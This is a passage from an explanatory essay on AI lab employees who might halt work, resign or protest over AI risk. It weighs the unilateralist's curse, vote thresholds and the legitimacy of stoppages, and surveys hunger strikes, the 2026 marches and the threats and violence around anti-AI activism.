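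A researcher who resigns from a large lab is usually in Rotblat's later position, since colleagues can carry on. The curse becomes a risk when a few people are indispensable. If any one of five teams could halt a lab by refusing to work, the most pessimistic team would decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this kind of veto with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, which one giantess refused to do. The May 2026 pledge has the reverse problem, because staff at the least worried lab could block a stoppage that would help.

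### Does a high trigger cure it?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should hold a majority vote and accept the result. A vote follows the middle opinion, so one badly mistaken person can't decide the outcome. Requiring 50 of 100 employees to sign before a stoppage begins has much the same effect, but only if people err independently. The table uses the same model to show the chance that a harmful stoppage goes ahead, assuming employees sign whenever they think it would help.

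| How employees' errors are related | One person decides | Any one of 100 can act | At least 50 of 100 must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Half the variation is common to everyone | 16% | 84% | 8% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Fifty signatures are no better evidence than one if everyone makes the same mistake. Lab staff read many of the same reports and forums, and some of those who are worried meet at the same private dinners. They also influence one another through the pledge, and people who sign because the total is rising don't add an independent opinion. Organisers could reduce this problem by collecting everyone's judgement privately before showing any totals. Support from several labs, or from people who usually disagree about AI, would be better evidence than the same number of signatures from one circle of friends.

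The trigger also has to be a share of the people who could sign. At a company of 5,000, about 800 employees would mistakenly favour the harmful stoppage in this model, so a trigger of 50 signers would not prevent it. The May scheme does not specify how many signers it would require at each lab, and 50 signers would be 10% of a lab of 500 but only 0.5% of a lab of 10,000.

A high trigger can also be too cautious. The model assumes that people act whenever they think it would help, but lab employees might have to give up millions of dollars to do so. Many who think a stoppage is right will not sign, so far more than a majority may need to support a stoppage before a majority signs.

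Bostrom and colleagues accept that other pressures against acting alone may sometimes outweigh the curse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that deferring to the group might not have improved history overall. They answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

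People can also correct for the curse without a vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the curse mainly affects people who don't allow for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the plan's value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. A researcher who alone thinks that a drastic step is justified should therefore ask why nobody else with the same information has taken it. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deferring to a group is "comply in action, defy in thought". The researcher can still argue openly for the step.

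It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is wrong may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can will lean towards going ahead. Many people who think nobody should build superintelligence, for example, have never applied to work at an AI lab, and others have left one. So if only 30% of staff want to stop, that is weak evidence that stopping would be a mistake. But a vote among staff also leaves out patients waiting for new treatments, and everyone else who would be affected by the result.

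### What would make a stoppage more legitimate?

A time limit on a work stoppage reduces the harm if the signers are wrong. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming. AI lab staff could likewise stop work for three months or until a particular event, such as an independent report on a lab's unreleased models. But a limit offers little protection if signers can keep renewing it. Asilomar is a better precedent for pausing than for public control, since scientists called the halt and worked out the rules for ending it.

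If the signers publish their reasons, outsiders can judge whether their concerns are justified. The signers would need to do more than say that AI is dangerous. They would need to explain what had changed, what evidence they could share, and what would persuade them to return. Much of the best evidence is confidential, so they may have to ask the company to let an independent evaluator examine it. If the company refuses, the public at least learns that the company turned down a chance to answer their concerns.

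Naming the signers helps people judge their expertise and interests. Readers of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, could see which of the named signers were executives. The organisers of a stoppage should also name their funders. The Daily Wire was suspicious of Coxon partly because officers of three advocacy groups shared his resignation post so quickly. It reported that all three groups, or their affiliates, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anyone. A common funder is poor evidence that Anthropic staged a resignation in which one of its researchers called it reckless, but organisers who disclose their funders at the start give people less reason for such suspicions.

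Making names public can be dangerous for employees before enough of them have signed. On 1 October OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Fried and Mills present the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. As a compromise, the May scheme keeps names secret until the stoppage begins, which protects people while they are most vulnerable and still lets the public know who is responsible.

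The most important condition is what the signers demand. If they demand a slowdown until they are satisfied, they put themselves in charge, but they can instead use their power to get a public body to decide, by demanding a stop until it has examined the evidence and reached a decision. The drawback of this second demand is that American law may protect strikers less when they are trying to influence a government than when they are bargaining with their employer.

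Employees would also have to choose which body should decide. Congress is elected, but only by Americans, and it may take years to act. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both labs and national governments. Such assemblies usually consist of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear from experts before they decide. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals will slow down together only if someone they all trust can check that they do. Evaluators hired by the labs, who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

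In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore complains that tech leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future, and sets out a plan to include the public. A worldwide assembly would answer that complaint better than any vote of lab staff, but no such body yet has the authority to make a lab stop or a striker go back to work. Setting one up would also take time, a serious drawback in an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening one in advance to set limits on what officials may do in a crisis, and having assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could also agree beforehand what kind of incident would justify a stoppage by employees and how long it should last.

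Signers should say in advance whether they would accept a decision they disliked. Suppose they stop work until a public body decides how fast AI should be developed, and after a fair hearing it decides that development should continue at full speed. If they continue the stoppage to force a different decision, they are claiming the right to set the speed themselves. If they end it, any of them who still think the work is wrong can refuse to do it, and the lab can give it to someone else.

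## Have outside campaigns persuaded employees to quit or refuse?

Since about 2023, people outside the labs have used online posts, protests and hunger strikes to ask employees to stop building more powerful AI. It is hard to find a researcher who says that one of these campaigns made them quit. Campaigners have had more success getting a few employees to state their views publicly.

### Appeals to conscience

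The post *Do you work at an AI lab?* addressed staff at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Meta. It told them they were smart enough to see through the industry's "self-deceit", that the technology would "explode", and that their consciences would not forgive them if they stayed. It was meant to make readers act on beliefs its author assumed they already held.

One commenter objected that such an appeal assumes the right choice is obvious and that anyone who chooses differently is lying to themselves. The commenter thought both assumptions were often false. It is like telling an atheist that they secretly know Jesus is God, which is unlikely to persuade them and will probably annoy them.

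Another commenter put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% but still thought worried staff should stay, because less worried people would replace them and those who stayed could one day press management together for a pause. Someone replied that the time for a pause had already come. The commenter also expected strikers to be fired. Someone, apparently the post's author, answered that a strike by expensive researchers would cause a media storm, so firing them would look terrible. Google fired the Project Nimbus protesters in 2024, which suggests that bad publicity offers little protection, although a lab might hesitate longer before firing its best researchers.

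A second LessWrong post compared capabilities researchers to people paid to push a bus full of children towards a cliff. The author argued that since the pushers' own children are on the bus, it makes no sense to keep pushing just because someone else would otherwise get the money, and that each researcher could therefore decide to stop without waiting for anyone else. The post suggested a desk plaque saying that its owner refuses capabilities work while safety lags behind.

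The argument is strongest if the bus is certain to go over. A commenter pointed out that a typical researcher might put the risk at 10% and expect to be replaced easily, in which case the collective action problem returns. The author replied that a 10% chance of killing a busload of children is still a good reason not to push. This is a reasonable defence of refusing to take part, but it doesn't show that one person's refusal would slow AI development.

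In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau made a more modest request. They addressed people who had joined labs to make AI safer but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race, and urged them to say so publicly. This largely avoids the charge of presuming to know what employees believe, because the request is meant for people who already agree.

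Several lab employees answered, including a capabilities researcher at Anthropic who wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. The researcher said they were writing partly to make such openness more normal. They thought their work did more good than harm because it gave Anthropic more influence, but said they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other labs felt the same way and they could expect rivals to cooperate.

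An OpenAI employee thought there was only a tiny chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades, and felt good about speeding up the company's work. They opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, though they would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. The Google DeepMind safety researcher who preferred internal memos to public demands also thought a ban was politically unrealistic. The researcher wrote that critics should remember that lab employees might simply disagree with them before concluding that the employees are corrupt.

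These replies support the commenter who objected to the charge of self-deceit. The OpenAI employee would need better evidence of danger, and the DeepMind researcher would need to believe that a ban could happen. The Anthropic researcher already accepted most of the campaigners' case and wanted to know what people at other labs would do. A conditional pledge could help show that. Lab employees who comment on LessWrong aren't typical, but they are probably easier for these campaigners to persuade than most of their colleagues.

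### Hunger strikes

PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that protest outside labs, disagree about breaking the law. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 and that it now has local chapters and a separate American organisation. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, and the two men founded Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office. Stop AI's main demand is that governments permanently ban artificial general intelligence and shut down OpenAI, which employees could not do themselves.

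Reichstadter appealed to employees more directly. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he called on the company's "management, directors, and employees" to stop what they were doing and repair the harm they had caused. He also wanted Anthropic to use its resources to help end the global AI race through international negotiations, and he wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

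Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a second strike outside DeepMind's London office a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In a statement that Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. His specific demand was milder than Reichstadter's, since DeepMind would have to halt development only if other companies did too. Within about a week, Trazzi fainted and, on the advice of two doctors, ended his strike. Reichstadter continued for 30 days, according to Futurism.

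A hunger strike can pressure a company that fears being blamed for a death, and can draw attention because the striker is visibly suffering for the cause. A sceptic replying to *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* thought this one could not coerce the company and would mostly reach people who already agreed. The second prediction was too pessimistic. *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduces Trazzi's documentary about the protest, lists coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. But the coverage doesn't show whether anyone at the labs changed their mind.

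Two weeks into the strike, Anthropic had not publicly responded. Reichstadter had given a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and planned to continue the strike until he got one. In announcing his documentary, Trazzi said that DeepMind employees had supported the London protest internally, but not how many had or whether they did anything as a result. Employees who sympathise with a hunger striker are more likely to say so than those who find the protest foolish, so strikers could easily overestimate their support.

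### The 2026 marches

PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a "March Against the Machines" in London on 28 February 2026, according to NBC News Clone's *Anti-AI groups distance themselves from violence in wake of Sam Altman attack*. Trazzi organised marches in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race.

| Date | Where protesters gathered | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Dozens, perhaps as many as 200 | Chief executives promise to pause if every other lab does |
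| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds | The same promise |
| 17 September | Outside Dreamforce, a business technology conference | About two dozen | City government declares an "AI Emergency" and enforces a pause |

Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported dozens of protesters in March, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported hundreds in July. The September figure comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and the demand comes from Trazzi's notice in *Michaël Trazzi's quick takes*, which appears to announce the same protest. In October, protesters outside OpenAI joined a nationwide call for a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation by Congress, according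 to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

After the March protest, Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that conversations about extinction among wealthy technologists would not bring hundreds of people onto the streets, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could. The larger crowd in July fits this argument. Thirteen groups joined the July march, and Trazzi quotes the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from groups such as those opposing data centres.

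A protest that attracts more of the public may be less welcoming to lab staff. *You should come to the AI protest* addressed employees who were nervous about joining the protest in July, and warned them to expect shouts of "Quit Your Job". It argued that if employees stayed home to avoid the shouts, people would hear nothing else.

The author also told employees who feared looking like hypocrites that an engineer, unlike a nurse or an artist, could say that they were building these systems and still wanted them to slow down. Staff need not feel that they were protesting against their own company, the author argued, because its leaders had already hinted that they would support a joint pause. The author admitted that being photographed was a real risk but pointed to California's protection for political activity. The author suggested going only if enough colleagues came, because if ten went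 together, the story would be about employees attending rather than about any one of them.

Attending a march is much easier than quitting, and an employee who attends may learn which colleagues would do more. Organisers could find out whether employees attend by asking lab staff to report their attendance anonymously. They cannot work this out from crowd totals, because 200 marchers might include 50 researchers or none.

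Discouragingly few people came to the September march. Organisers asked AI company employees to join it nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and five days after Amodei called for slower development. But they gave only a few days' notice, and the march took place on a Thursday morning, when most employees would have had to miss work.

### Argument, shame and practical help

Campaigners can use moral arguments to try to make leaving seem more worthwhile to an employee. They can also try to make staying more uncomfortable by shaming the employee, so that they expect disapproval from friends, strangers or their own conscience. Or they can make leaving easier by offering a job, legal advice or money.

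Each approach suits a different kind of employee. A researcher who agrees with the campaigners but depends on a work visa needs a job offer more than a better argument. A job offer won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Shaming may work on people who agree and can afford to leave but would rather not think about the danger.

Reichstadter's protest used both argument and shame. He told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." An employee who already feels guilty might take this as an invitation, but one who joined Anthropic to prevent a disaster may hear only a stranger calling them wicked, and become more loyal to colleagues who know them better.

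PauseAI takes the opposite view of tone, writing in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it wants its community to be open, respectful and welcoming. This tone makes it easier for an employee to talk to protesters without first admitting to having done something terrible, but it may also make it easier to have a pleasant conversation and then go back to work.

*Do you work at an AI lab?* offered modest practical help. It included a resignation email to copy and an offer from the author to personally help readers find another job. It also told readers that they could quit at any time, whatever their contract said, and that they should doubt any clause requiring them to repay a signing bonus. This is poor legal advice for such a wide audience. For example, a Baidu engineer who sent the email, which resigns "effective immediately", could break China's rules on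 notice. The post also did not cover visas or unvested shares, which matter far more to many employees than the wording of an email.

A commenter on the bus post hoped that a generous billionaire would hire capabilities researchers to work on alignment instead. Such an offer would reduce the loss of income and might solve the visa problem, although it would not replace a typical Anthropic employee's shares. It would also give researchers something to do next, which moral appeals tend to leave out. An offer to a whole team could be especially useful, because its members could follow their consciences without leaving their colleagues.

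Public gratitude is an easier form of support to offer. MoveOn's petition *AI scientists and engineers sounding the alarm about safety*, which thanked lab employees who had spoken out, had 500 signatures by 3 September 2024. Its organisers hoped that others would follow and wanted workers to know that the public was watching. Praise lets employees imagine being admired for speaking out, and unlike shaming, it doesn't give those who stay a reason to feel attacked. But thanks from 500 strangers are unlikely to matter much to someone deciding whether to give up millions of dollars.

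### Has any of it worked?

The protesters' best claim to have influenced an executive concerns Demis Hassabis, who said at Davos in January 2026, four months after the hunger strike outside DeepMind, that he would be open to a conditional pause. According to SFist (2026), Stop the AI Race describes this as its main request to DeepMind. The timing is consistent with the strike having influenced Hassabis, but he may have reached this view independently. He had also not made a firm promise. When Stop the AI Race announced its second march, it was still asking him to say publicly whether he would pause if every other major company did.

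The best-documented resignations of 2026 were not caused by outside campaigns. Coxon left over Anthropic's plans. *Why I left Google DeepMind* and Biddle recount that Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over military work. Campaigners against military AI might claim some credit for an atmosphere that made such resignations easier, but people who protest about extinction have a weaker claim.

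The departures of Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels are closer to what the protesters wanted. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in September that both had left DeepMind after raising concerns about safety. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, and Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. The protesters share these concerns, but alignment researchers had been discussing them long before the protests, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the protesters influenced either man.

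Campaigns may also have effects that don't appear in resignation statements. An employee who walks past a hunger striker every morning for a month might take a colleague's doubts more seriously, and a student might decide never to apply. But a protest might also convince an employee that critics of AI are fanatics. Researchers could ask people who leave the labs, and people who turn down jobs there, what first made them reconsider. They would also need to ask employees who stayed, because otherwise a campaign that persuaded two people to quit but made 50 others less willing to listen would look like a success.

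### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving information that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, might want to hurt employees. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the company told staff to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of OpenAI's security team later said there was no sign of an active threat.

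Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It had expelled him, alerted the police and notified security staff at the labs. It also said it wished no harm on anyone, "including the people developing artificial superintelligence". Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April. PauseAI US said that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, and that its own volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law.

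A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports, and he pleaded not guilty. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI said he had never held a role in the group or attended its events.

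Stop AI said the suspect had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Some campaigners have gone further. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after a clip emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the labs' work.

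PauseAI argues that organised protest makes violence less likely, because frightened people who have no peaceful movement to join may act alone. Transformer makes a similar point, noting that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Both arguments are plausible, but a group that gives hundreds of members something useful to do may still frighten a stranger who reads its posts at home.

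Some threats come from people who aren't worried about superintelligence. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes an applicant for a job at Anthropic who allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. But staff who receive such threats may not distinguish carefully between their sources. People who have been hiding their badges on the way home are less likely to stop and talk to protesters at the door, even peaceful ones.

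PauseAI US tries to reduce this fear by turning away signs with images such as blood, banning figurative language that could sound like a threat, and assigning a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. Companies have also become more watchful. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security strategy includes monitoring activism as a potential threat. The company has good reason to look out for violence, but an employee thinking of joining a lawful march might now wonder whether its security team would be watching.
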